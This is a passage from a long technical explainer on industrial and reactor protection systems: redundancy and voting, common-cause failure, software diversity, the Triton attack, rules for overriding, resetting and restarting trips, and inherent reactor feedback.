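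| Channels needed for a trip | Missed trips per million demands, all failures independent | Missed trips per million, 5 percent of failures shared | False trips per million, all failures independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 590 | 19,900 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 19,400 | 100 |
| Two of three | 300 | 770 | 300 |
| One from each of two pairs | 200 | 680 | 400 |
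| Two of four | 4 | 500 | 590 |

The false-trip column assumes that each channel has a 1 percent chance of a false signal. Shared causes also add to false trips. For example, a power supply failure can trip several fail-safe channels at once. The row with two pairs shows the arrangement at Hatch.

If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, adding a fourth channel cuts missed trips by only a third, and adding a fifth channel would barely reduce them further. The 5 percent is illustrative, and the model is crude because a real shared cause may disable only two channels. But the pattern holds for any realistic share, so once a system has three or four channels, its designers gain more by removing shared causes than by adding channels.

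The fourth channel is still useful during testing. With only three channels, technicians put the one being tested in the tripped state. The NRC explains that either of the other two can then trip the reactor alone. On the figures above, this raises the chance of a false trip to 2 percent during the test. With four channels, technicians can avoid this by bypassing the one being tested.

The equipment that counts the votes can also fail, so Combustion Engineering gave each of the six possible pairs of channels its own logic circuit, and any one of the six can open the trip breakers. Both channels in a pair must detect the same problem. If one channel detects high pressure and another detects low coolant flow, the reactor keeps running. This prevents false trips from unrelated faults, but it can also keep the reactor running when both readings are correct.

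Railways can use a stricter rule. In a common arrangement, two signalling computers work out separately whether a train may proceed, and stop it if they disagree. Either computer can therefore stop the train alone, which makes missed trips rare but causes many false ones. Where needless stops would be too disruptive, railways add a third computer or a standby pair.

### What the US design criteria require

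General Design Criteria 21 to 24 in the US licensing rules for reactors deal with the reliability of protection systems. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (2007) quotes them and shows NRC reviewers how to apply them.

- **Criterion 21** says that no single failure may disable the protection function. Taking a channel out of service must not use up the required redundancy, unless the designer can show that the system is reliable enough without it. Technicians must be able to test each channel while the reactor runs.
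- **Criterion 22** covers independence. Earthquakes, accidents, maintenance and testing must not defeat the redundant channels together, and designers must use diversity "to the extent practical".
- **Criterion 23** requires the system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state when it loses power or becomes disconnected. The same applies to heat, fire, steam, water and radiation, some of which an accident may itself produce.
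- **Criterion 24** separates protection from control. If a control component fails, or a component that the two systems share, what remains must still meet every requirement for a protection system.

None of these criteria sets a numerical target. Criterion 29 requires "an extremely high probability" that protection will work during foreseeable disturbances. The NRC judges this mainly by whether the design meets the other criteria, partly because a very low failure rate is hard to prove.

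Physical separation means different rooms, different cable routes and fire barriers. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency cooling systems together because cables for redundant equipment ran close to each other. Electrical separation means separate power supplies, with isolating devices wherever a signal has to cross from one system to another.

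Computers need a further kind of separation, because a faulty message can do harm even where no damaging current can pass. A one-way link blocks such messages in hardware. For example, an optical fibre may have a transmitter at the protection end and only a receiver at the control end, so that operators can see what the protection system is doing but nothing can travel back. *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide by NRC staff, lists such a device as one acceptable way to prevent unauthorized electronic access.

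Voting makes it harder to keep channels independent, because they have to exchange information to vote. Under the draft guide, the path from sensor to actuator must not depend on how any one channel performs. In practice, each channel makes its own decision and sends the others little more than the result. The others must still be able to trip the reactor if that message is late, garbled or missing.

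### When control and protection share a sensor

Criterion 24 limits shared equipment but allows some, and there are decent reasons to share. Every extra pressure or level sensor needs another line into the reactor's piping, which may leak, and another calibration, which someone may get wrong. Operators also tend to notice a drifting sensor sooner if the plant's control system uses it.

The drawback is that one bad sensor can both cause a disturbance and disable a channel that should detect it. Suppose a steam generator's water-level sensor does this by sticking at a high reading. If two of three protection channels must agree to trip the reactor, both remaining channels now have to work, and the chance of a missed trip is about 2 percent.

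With a fourth channel, two of the remaining three are enough and the chance falls back to 3 in 10,000. A plant with three protection channels and a separate control sensor gets the same result, because a fault in the control sensor leaves all three channels intact. Sharing sensors between control and protection is therefore defensible if the designer adds an extra channel, as Westinghouse did. The control system can also follow the middle of three readings, so that a single bad sensor no longer disturbs the plant. These calculations don't show whether the isolating devices between the two systems will work, a question that doesn't arise with separate sensors.

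### A different way to shut down

Copies of a good design share its flaws. Diversity protects against shared flaws by doing the same job in another way. Protection systems already have some diversity, because they can detect a pipe break from either pressure or water level. Criterion 26 also requires it for the shutdown itself, with two independent means of controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles. One uses control rods, and the other usually adds boron, a strong neutron absorber, to the water.

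Boron normally enters slowly, so it does not replace a fast trip. Engineers call a disturbance in which the rods fail to go in an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). NRC staff guidance traces the agency's concern about common-cause failure to early 1969. The rule on ATWS, 10 CFR 50.62, followed only in 1984, the year after Salem. Its demands depend on the type of reactor:

- All pressurized water reactors need separate equipment that starts the backup supply of water to the steam generators and trips the turbine.
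- Those built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, diverse system for cutting the power to the control rods. Westinghouse plants do not, because analysis indicated that the pressure in them would stay tolerable if the other equipment worked.
- Boiling water reactors need a second set of valves to release the air that holds the rods out, and a system that injects boron. They must also stop their recirculation pumps automatically. With less flow, more steam bubbles form around the fuel, and the chain reaction slows even if no rod moves.

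A rough calculation shows that even a mediocre backup is valuable if it fails independently of the main system. Suppose a reactor needs a trip once a year and its protection fails 5 times in 10,000 demands, the common-cause figure above. Each reactor would fail to trip about once in 2,000 years, and a fleet of 94 would have such a failure about every 21 years. Adding a second system that fails once in 100 demands, independently of the first, would lengthen the fleet's interval to about 2,100 years.

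The rule does not require complete diversity. The second system has to differ from the first only "from sensor output" onwards, so both may rely on the same sensors. The additional valves and breakers also act on the same rods, so if the rods jammed, only the boron and the pump trip would help.

### Independent programmers, related mistakes

Software makes a common-cause failure more likely to disable every channel. Relays wear out at different times, but four copies of a program contain the same errors, and the same plant conditions can trigger them in all four channels at once. An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs and let the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. If the teams' mistakes were independent, the probability of several programs failing together could be calculated by multiplying their individual failure probabilities, as with hardware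 channels.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

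Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The count may be too low, because the comparison could not reveal a mistake that the reference program shared with all the others.

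Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) had already worked this out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two programs both fail, averaged over all inputs, is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

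Programs written in complete isolation still tend to fail together, because their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 99 percent of inputs never cause trouble, and each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on the rest. A single program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000.

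Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later examined the faults behind the shared failures and found that logically unrelated errors could produce wrong answers on the same awkward inputs.

The experiment drew strong criticism, chiefly from Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues there. They argued that it was not a fair test of the method because it used students, set them a small problem, and lacked the full method's strict procedures and testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight and Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the hypothesis that versions fail independently of one another, and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. They pointed out that the Los Angeles experiments had also used students, and that their critics had misdescribed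 the procedures.

The reply is convincing on the narrow point that independence cannot simply be assumed. One well-run counterexample is enough to show this, and the Eckhardt and Lee result explains why independence should usually fail. The critics are right that the size of the effect in one student exercise does not carry over to industrial software. Diversity still helped in the experiment. Groups of three of the 27 programs, voting by majority, failed on average less than a tenth as often as single programs, although independent failures would have given an improvement of several hundred times.

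Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) that two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen when the teams writing them use deliberately different methods, because the inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. For a reactor, this favours two programs that use measurements of different quantities over two that process the same readings.

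EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, has argued against relying too heavily on diversity. It says that separately written software adds complexity and helps little when the error lies in the requirements, because every team works from the same faulty requirements. EPRI prefers defensive design, which removes whole classes of error or the conditions that would trigger them. The point about requirements is sound, but it applies less to a backup whose requirements differ from the main system's.

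### The dispute over the EPR

In 2009 these questions delayed the EPR, a large pressurized water reactor from the French company Areva. The reactor was under construction in Finland and France and under assessment in Britain, and it used computers for both control and protection. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the British regulator raised a formal issue over this architecture on 16 April. The British, French and Finnish regulators published a joint objection on 2 November.

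The regulators objected that the control and protection systems exchanged too many signals in too complicated a way, so a fault in one might spread to the other. They said the designers had not shown that this could not happen, though they did not predict a particular fault. Areva and the utilities agreed to change the design.

The remedies differed by country. The British version gained a backup protection system with no computers, and one-way links from the protection system to less important equipment. Finland also required a hardwired backup. France accepted its plant without one after the utility provided further justification. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reports that countries generally accept that a diverse backup can cope with a common-cause failure of the main system, but have not agreed on how different the backup must be or whether it may use programmable parts.

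### US policy on digital protection

Since 1993, US policy on digital protection has required an applicant to suppose that a common-cause failure disables the digital system during each event in the plant's accident analysis, and to calculate the result with realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse way to perform that function or a substitute for it. The backup need not be safety-grade equipment if its quality is sufficient. The control room also needs displays and manual controls independent of the computers.

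NRC's commissioners have since loosened this by approving wider use of risk estimates, and of measures other than diversity, in deciding whether a design copes with a common-cause failure. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would update the standard that protection systems must meet. The new standard has a clause on common-cause failure, but NRC would make binding only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address such failures. The rest would be guidance, so an applicant could argue for other methods.

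NRC has recently approved two different uses of digital equipment. NuScale's small reactor, whose current version was approved in May 2025, divides its four channels between two kinds of programmable chip. If a flaw disables every chip of one kind, two channels remain, which is enough for a trip. Limerick, in Pennsylvania, will be the first operating US plant to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital protection system (NRC, 2026). The owner, Constellation (2026), expects the $167 million project to improve reliability, diagnostics and resistance to cyberattack. The work will proceed in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. Better diagnostics should expose broken channels sooner, which lowers p, but with several systems merged into one, a shared flaw would disable more functions at once.

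The design criteria may become more flexible. A July 2026 NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria by justifying the departure in their application, rather than obtaining a formal exemption as they must now. Comments were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was not yet final in late October, when NRC completed a different rule, on the use of government test data. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the president's 2025 order to reform the agency.

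The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, generally supports the July proposal but has reservations that bear on trips. Its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) questions draft guidance that any design complying with the licensing rules automatically has enough layers of protection. The committee accepts this for large water-cooled reactors, since requirements such as the ATWS rule grew out of experience with them. It doubts that these requirements are enough for reactors with unfamiliar coolants and highly integrated protection systems. It also warns that in some very small reactors, a power surge without a scram could do much more damage than a loss of cooling.

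### Triton

All the calculations so far treat failures as accidents. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia deliberately attacked the protection system. Their malware, known as Triton, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The security company FireEye investigated the attack and made it public that December. In 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

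Each controller had three processors that voted. This protects well against random faults, but an intruder who can change the program can change it in all three processors, so the share of common-cause failures is effectively 100 percent. Designers also multiply the chance that control fails by the chance that protection fails to estimate the chance that both fail, which assumes the two are independent. An attacker can make both fail together by disabling the protection first and then disturbing the process.

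Nobody was hurt, because the controllers detected faults caused by the attack and shut the plant down twice. FireEye reported that the redundant processors had failed a cross-check. Fail-safe design and cross-checking therefore had some value against an adversary, but luck also helped, because the intruders made mistakes. Staff attributed the first shutdown, in June, to an equipment fault and restarted the plant. They discovered the intrusion only after the second shutdown, in August.

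The attack is also a security reason to separate protection from other networks. A hardwired relay cannot be reprogrammed remotely, and a one-way link that only sends data out gives an attacker no way in. The Triconex controllers also had a key switch on the front that blocks changes to the program while the switch is set to "run". This works only if staff turn the key back to "run" after each authorized change.

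## Who may override a trip, reset it and restart

A key switch on a safety controller works only if the right people hold the key and use it properly. Every protection system therefore has rules about who may start a trip, prevent one in advance, cut one short, or end one so that the process can restart. Engineers have made it easy to start a trip and deliberately difficult to do the other three.

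Many of the rules are in standards that committees of manufacturers, plant owners and regulators negotiate clause by clause. A clause that stays in a standard through several editions is good evidence that the profession agrees on the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule prevents accidents, because nobody runs comparable plants without it.

### Starting a trip by hand

US reactors must have a manual trip as well as the automatic one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, explained how to provide it in *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (AEC, 1973). The switches should be in the control room, within easy reach. They must set off everything the automatic system would, including supporting equipment, so that operators don't have to operate pumps and valves one by one. The manual and automatic routes should share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final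 devices in the chain.

At Salem, the automatic signal relied on one mechanism in each trip breaker, and that mechanism stuck. The manual switch also sent current to a second coil, which opened the breakers.

The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes two boiling water reactors proposed for Texas. Operators could trip either reactor with a pair of manual switches or with the switch that selects its operating mode, and neither method would depend on the sensors or the automatic logic.

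Operators do not have to prove that a trip is necessary before they start one, because a late trip can destroy the reactor, while a needless one usually loses only some output.

### Preventing a trip

Some bypasses are part of normal operation. A reactor's turbine valves are closed during startup, so a trip triggered by closed valves would prevent it from starting. In the Texas design, the protection system disables that trip when low steam pressure at the turbine indicates low power, and restores it when the pressure rises. The trip for low water in the reactor vessel has no such bypass, because low water is not acceptable in any operating mode.

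Designers must not rely on operators to remove a bypass, because operators might forget. NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), which tells NRC staff how to review safety systems, requires removal to be automatic. The operator "shall have no role" in it, but may still take steps to prevent an unnecessary trip.

Technicians also need bypasses for testing and repair. The same guidance limits their use to qualified staff, who must first get permission from the control room operator. In the Texas design, each of the four divisions of trip logic has its own key-operated bypass switch, and interlocks prevent anyone from bypassing more than one division at a time.

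### Emergency equipment that ignores its own trips

An emergency diesel generator has trips that stop the engine if, for example, its cooling water gets too hot. Running a hot engine may ruin it, but in an accident protecting the engine may be the wrong priority, because stopping it may leave the reactor without cooling.

US plants therefore bypass many of these trips automatically when an emergency signal starts the equipment. According to the NRC's *Issue 110*, a diesel generator typically keeps the trips for low oil pressure, excessive speed and major electrical faults inside the generator, any of which could destroy it quickly. As many as nine others only sound an alarm, and the operators decide whether to shut the generator down.

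An NRC staff memorandum in 1984 asked whether this was wise. If all the trips stayed active, the equipment would be less likely to destroy itself, and operators might have time to correct the fault and restart it. The staff tested the idea on a simplified plant with two diesel generators and several pumps. They estimated the chance of core damage each time the emergency equipment started:

| Trips left active | Assumed rate at which running equipment stops | Chance of core damage |
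|---|---|---|
| Essential trips only | Existing rate | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| All trips | Doubled | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| All trips | Five times higher | 3.4 in 10,000 |

The staff chose the factors of two and five to show the direction of the effect and believed the real increase would be much smaller. The model also gave little credit to early trips that might prevent worse damage later. Operating records support the bypass better, because they show more spurious trips of this equipment than valid ones. The NRC dropped the issue and left the practice as it was.

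### Letting the trip finish

A trip often removes the condition that caused it. When a reactor trips on high pressure, the control rods go in and the pressure falls back below the setpoint. If the protection system then cancelled the trip, the rods might stop partway. Latching prevents this. In the Texas design, once the measured value has been past the setpoint long enough for the logic to register it, the rods go all the way in, whatever the value does next.

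The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers wrote this principle into IEEE 279, its standard for reactor protection systems (IEEE 1970). The standard required that a protective action, once begun, go to completion, and that the plant return to operation only through deliberate operator action. The institute withdrew IEEE 279 in 1984, but the successor standard, IEEE 603, kept a clause on completion (IEEE 2009). NRC reviewers check circuit diagrams for the latching that makes completion possible.

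During balloting on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, engineers questioned whether the requirement for operator action meant that equipment could never stop by itself. A pump that refills a reactor vessel, for instance, ought to stop when the vessel is full. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, reports that the committee clarified the difference between controlling a protective action, which includes ending it, and returning the system to normal. Equipment may do the first automatically, but the second requires a person.

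The 1991 edition of IEEE 603, which US rules adopted, explicitly allows deliberate operator intervention and devices that protect the equipment itself. This matters little for control rods, which finish moving within seconds, but much more for emergency cooling, which may run for hours while operators adjust flows and decide which pumps they still need.

### Reset and restart at a reactor

Resetting a trip restores the protection system so that it can trip again. To restart the reactor, operators must then withdraw the control rods in a separate procedure. General Electric's boiling water reactors block the reset for about 10 seconds to give the rods time to go in.

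Operators sometimes need to reset a trip to make the reactor safer. At Browns Ferry Unit 3, where the shutdown took four attempts, water in the receiving volume had kept many rods from going in fully. Operators had to reset the trip to let the water drain before they could try again. A rule against any reset until the rods were fully in would have kept them from draining the water.

Under NRC guidance, a computer-based safety system that restarts after a power failure should not move valves and pumps out of their safe positions. An operator decides when to do that, although the system may still respond to a genuine safety signal.

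*Resetting Protective Devices*, an operating guide for nuclear facilities, advises staff to understand and correct the cause of a trip before they reset the device. After the first failure at Salem in February 1983, the staff's review was too shallow to reveal that the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted the reactor. They discovered this only while investigating the second failure three days later. The NRC then did its own evaluation before Unit 1 could restart, and it later told all US plants to set up formal reviews of unplanned trips.

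Plant managers can usually authorize a restart after such a review. But if the reactor exceeded a safety limit in its licence, federal rules forbid a restart until the NRC approves it. After these more serious events, the decision therefore belongs to a regulator that, unlike the company running the plant, doesn't lose money while the reactor is idle.

### Lockout and automatic reclosing on grids

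Grid engineers handle restart differently depending on what has failed. A fault inside a transformer usually means permanent damage, and restoring the current could start a fire. The relay that detects the fault therefore trips a lockout relay, which opens all the breakers around the transformer and blocks them from closing until someone resets the lockout relay by hand, normally after an inspection.

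Engineers commonly estimate that about 80 percent of faults on overhead lines clear once the breakers cut the current. Lightning, for example, may cause an arc across an insulator that goes out when the current stops. Many lines therefore have automatic reclosing, which restores the current without human approval. The breakers first have to stay open long enough for the hot gas to stop conducting. A common rule of thumb for this delay, in cycles at 60 hertz, is 10.5 + V/34.5, where V is the line voltage in kilovolts. For a 230-kilovolt line, it gives about 17 cycles, or 0.29 seconds. If the fault is still there, the relay trips the line again. After a set number of attempts, the line locks out and stays off until a person restores it.

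The choice between the two can be expressed as a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that the fault is still present, H the cost of restoring power to a live fault, and W the cost of waiting for a person. Waiting always costs W. An automatic attempt costs nothing if the fault has gone, and H + W if it has not. The attempt is worthwhile when q(H + W) is less than W, which is the same as

qH < (1 − q)W

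With q = 0.2, reclosing is the better choice unless hitting a live fault is more than four times as harmful as waiting. If q is 0.95, as it might be for a transformer, reclosing is better only if hitting a live fault is less than a nineteenth as harmful as waiting. Reclosing onto a live fault in a transformer could cause an explosion, so engineers choose lockout. The comparison leaves out harm to other people, which later proved important.

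Restoring customers after load shedding needs wider authority than restoring one line. Reconnecting them too early can drag the frequency down again, and a local operator may not know how much spare generation the rest of the grid has. In Britain, distribution companies must wait for an instruction from the national system operator. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that two companies reconnected customers without waiting during a power cut that affected more than a million people. The grid recovered, but Ofgem concluded that the early reconnection could have jeopardized the recovery. The companies agreed to pay £1.5 million between them.

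### Brakes and machines

A train driver usually has to take part in ending a brake demand, but the rules depend on what caused it. Under the European Train Control System, if a train has only exceeded its permitted speed, its brakes can be released once it has slowed enough, although a country may require it to stop first if the emergency brake came on. If a train has passed the end of its authority to move, it must stop completely, and the driver must then acknowledge the trip and obtain a new authority.

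Britain's TPWS holds the brakes on for about a minute after it intervenes. The driver must then speak to the signaller before moving, but on much of the fleet the equipment does not enforce this rule. A driver who believes that the equipment has tripped for no reason can release the brakes and carry on, possibly past a red signal. British railways call this "reset and continue". The equipment has worked correctly and remains active, but the driver has misunderstood the trip and overridden it. Isolating the train's equipment, an issue in the inquiries into the Southall crash, removes the protection altogether.

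Machinery standards separate reset from restart more strictly. After a safety gate stops a robot, someone may walk into its enclosure without the person at the controls knowing. Under ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, the machine must stay stopped until conditions are safe. Where the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the operator performs it with a separate, deliberate action, and it must work only if all the safety functions are operating. The reset must not start any motion itself, but only allow the control system to accept a separate start command. The reset button must be outside the danger zone, at a spot where the operator can see that nobody is inside.

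### The trains that could not restart

Latching can cause needless disruption when its trigger turns out to be harmless. During the British power cut of 9 August 2019, the grid frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. It stayed below 49 hertz for about 33 seconds and was back at 50 within four minutes. Most electric trains kept running, but 29 trains of two related types, built by Siemens and operated by Govia Thameslink Railway, shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency reaching 49 hertz.

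Drivers eventually restarted seven of the trains by resetting the battery supply. The other 22 needed a technician to connect a laptop, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). The operator sent 18 technicians at first, and some of the trains were hard to reach. Two other trains were trapped behind the disabled ones, and passengers had to leave 30 trains, some of them on the open track. The disruption cancelled 371 services and cut short 220 more, and the network took up to a day to recover fully.

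The 22 trains and the seven ran different versions of the software, the newer of which was meant to improve safety. Under the older version, a driver could clear almost any shutdown with a battery reset. Siemens had recognized that a driver trying to keep to the timetable might do this without knowing the cause, and so restore power to a damaged component that could start a fire or electrocute someone. The new version added a permanent lock-out for conditions that a reset might make worse, and Siemens included low supply frequency among them.

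Siemens later accepted that this was a mistake. The trains apparently shut down at low frequency to keep their electrical equipment from interfering with signalling circuits, a risk that ends when the frequency recovers. In the earlier comparison, this means q was close to zero. The Office of Rail and Road concluded that an automatic reset would probably have minimized the disruption without adding risk, and Siemens agreed to change the software.

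W was also much larger than the designers seem to have assumed. Most permanent lock-outs respond to a fault on one train, which one technician can deal with. A drop in frequency reaches every train at once, and trains with the same software all respond in the same way. Requiring a person to attend was reasonable for a single train, but nobody had enough people to attend to all the trains at once.

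### The data centres that counted to three

Five years later, a trip that latched interacted badly with one that reset automatically. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the part of the eastern US grid that serves most of Virginia. The fault was permanent, but the reclosing equipment could not distinguish it from a temporary one, so it repeatedly restored power from both ends of the line, and the line tripped each time. NERC's *Incident Review* records six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. The utility's protection worked correctly throughout.

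Each fault caused a sharp dip in voltage at nearby data centres. Their backup supplies are designed to take over during a dip, and ordinary battery systems return the load to the grid automatically when the voltage recovers. But many of the data centres also had a scheme that counted the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the scheme moved the whole load to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025) called this philosophy "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

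The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load. About 1,260 megawatts of that disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Some other installations, which use a flywheel and a diesel engine, also usually have to be reconnected to the grid manually.

Each rule had a reason. Repeated dips may mean that a longer power cut is coming, and batteries cannot power a data centre for long. Reclosing restores most lines within seconds. But each attempt to restore the line also moved the data centres closer to disconnecting, and neither owner could see the other's settings. The consequences were mild this time. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 107 percent of normal before operators lowered it by switching off voltage-support equipment. Reconnection caused no significant problems, but NERC warned that it could in future if large loads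 reconnect in an uncontrolled way, and suggested that grid operators agree on the rate of reconnection in advance.

The problem has since grown. On 22 July 2026, a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia pulled loose, and about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. Preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, show that load again left the grid while the line was reclosing. That loss raised the voltage, which caused a second group of roughly 1,100 megawatts to leave. Customers reconnected within 30 minutes this time.

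PJM says that data centres disconnect too early. It expects minimum requirements for staying connected to become part of federal reliability standards in 2027. A first set of standards, due by the end of 2026, will not include them. Such requirements would reduce needless disconnections, but somebody would still have to decide how to end the remaining ones.

### Should people be able to override protection?

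The case against allowing an override is that people are likely to use it just after a fault, when they are most prone to mistakes and may be under pressure to keep the process running. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back emergency cooling that it needed. Siemens had a similar and reasonable concern about drivers who reset and continue, although the resulting lock-out covered too much. An intruder or an impatient manager could also exploit an override.

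One argument for allowing overrides is that designers set the limits and choose the safe state in advance but cannot foresee everything. The state they choose may be wrong for the actual situation, as when a train stops in a burning tunnel. In an emergency, US nuclear rules let a senior licensed operator approve a departure from the plant's licence if it is immediately necessary to protect the public and nothing the licence allows is clearly adequate. Another argument is that people who have no authorized way to override a troublesome trip may switch off the protective equipment permanently, which is worse than overriding it once.

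Whether a person should be able to override an automatic shutdown depends largely on whether they can have information the equipment lacks, and time to confirm it. Nobody can in the few seconds it takes control rods to move, so little is lost by making that action impossible to stop. Emergency cooling can last hours, which gives operators time to compare instruments, call in specialists and notice that a sensor has failed. A permanent ban on intervention would prevent them from using what they learn. IEEE 603 fits this distinction reasonably well, since it requires the automatic sequence to run to completion but still permits deliberate intervention.

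The case for requiring a person to approve a restart is strongest when the cause of the trip may still be present and the process can wait safely. A tripped reactor can usually wait if its cooling works. Passengers on a train without power on a hot day cannot wait long, and neither can a hospital without electricity. In those cases, designers need either a trigger narrow enough to justify locking the system out until a person resets it, or enough people to reset every system that might lock out at the same time.

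## Tests of reactors that shut down without a trip

A protection system has to detect a fault and then move something. In some reactors, the chain reaction weakens as the fuel, coolant or structure gets hotter, which can do part of the same job. Engineers have tested this effect at full power by removing the cooling without moving the control rods.

### How heat slows a chain reaction

Engineers describe the state of a chain reaction by its reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last. At steady power, reactivity is zero. A temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. If it is negative, warming slows the chain reaction, an effect called negative feedback. Suppose an error raises reactivity from zero to 0.1 percent, and the fuel's coefficient is −0.003 percent per degree Celsius, a typical figure for a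 water-cooled reactor. The fuel then has to warm by about 33 degrees to bring reactivity back to zero.

Several mechanisms contribute:

- **Fuel.** Uranium-238 strongly absorbs neutrons of certain speeds. In hotter fuel the atoms vibrate faster, which widens the range of speeds, so more neutrons disappear without causing fission. This is the Doppler effect, and it acts as soon as the fuel heats up.
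- **Coolant.** In most water-cooled reactors, the water also slows neutrons to the speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. Hot or boiling water is less dense and slows fewer of them.
- **Structure.** In a small fast reactor, which works without slowing its neutrons, expanding metal spreads the fuel out and lets more neutrons escape.

A coefficient can also be positive. Reactors of the Chernobyl type gained reactivity as their water boiled, and in the 1986 accident the shutdown itself added reactivity at first. General Design Criterion 11 in the US licensing rules requires that, at power, the net effect of a reactor's prompt feedback tend to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity. The feedback must oppose the increase but need not be strong enough to stop the reactor, and Criterion 20 still requires an automatic protection system.

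Negative feedback adds reactivity when a reactor cools. If a steam pipe breaks at a pressurized water reactor, the sudden cooling can, in the worst case, restart the chain reaction after the rods have gone in. Because the effect of feedback fades as the temperature falls, it does not latch like inserted rods, which stay in until somebody withdraws them.

### Inherent, passive and active safety

In the IAEA's terminology, which dates from 1991, a design is inherently safe against a particular hazard if its materials and basic concept eliminate that hazard. An active system needs outside power or continuing control, as a pump does. The IAEA sorts passive systems into four categories by what they may depend on:

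| Category | What the system may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No moving fluid, moving parts, signal or outside power | The metal cladding around the fuel |
| B | A moving fluid | Cooling by natural circulation |
| C | A moving fluid and moving parts | A relief valve held shut by a spring |
| D | A signal and stored energy to start, then passive operation | Control rods that fall when the trip logic releases them |

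An ordinary scram is thus a category D passive system, so the word "passive" can describe equipment that relies on sensors, logic and a command. The IAEA also advised against calling a whole reactor inherently safe. The German reactor safety organization GRS repeats this advice in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. It prefers to say that a reactor has inherently safe characteristics, because a design that rules out one accident may still be vulnerable to others.

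### Early experiments with power surges

Feedback can act much faster than any control rod. In 1953 and 1954, the US government's Argonne National Laboratory made sudden additions of reactivity to BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor. Steam formed around the fuel and drove out the water, which ended each power surge. For the last experiment, the team deliberately made the addition much larger. Feedback ended that surge too, but by then most of the fuel had melted, and the steam pressure blew the reactor apart with more force than the team had predicted. The later SPERT programme ran similar experiments on other cores. In 1962, one experiment caused a steam explosion that destroyed the core about 15 milliseconds after the power peaked.

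TRIGA research reactors, in service since 1958, routinely produce such surges. Their fuel contains hydrogen, which slows the neutrons, so heating the fuel immediately weakens the chain reaction. To start a surge, operators use compressed air to shoot a control rod out of the core. If this adds 1.4 percent reactivity, 0.7 percent beyond prompt critical, and neutron generations are 40 microseconds apart, the power grows 2.7-fold every 5.7 milliseconds (0.00004/0.007 seconds).

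If the coefficient is −0.01 percent per degree, 70 degrees of warming removes the excess, and the power peaks. The fuel keeps heating as the power falls, so the total rise is about 140 degrees. Most of the pulse passes within 20 milliseconds, before the rods in an ordinary trip would begin to fall.

In this simple model, doubling the excess doubles the temperature rise. Feedback can therefore stop a surge too late to prevent fuel damage, as it did at BORAX-I.

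### EBR-II

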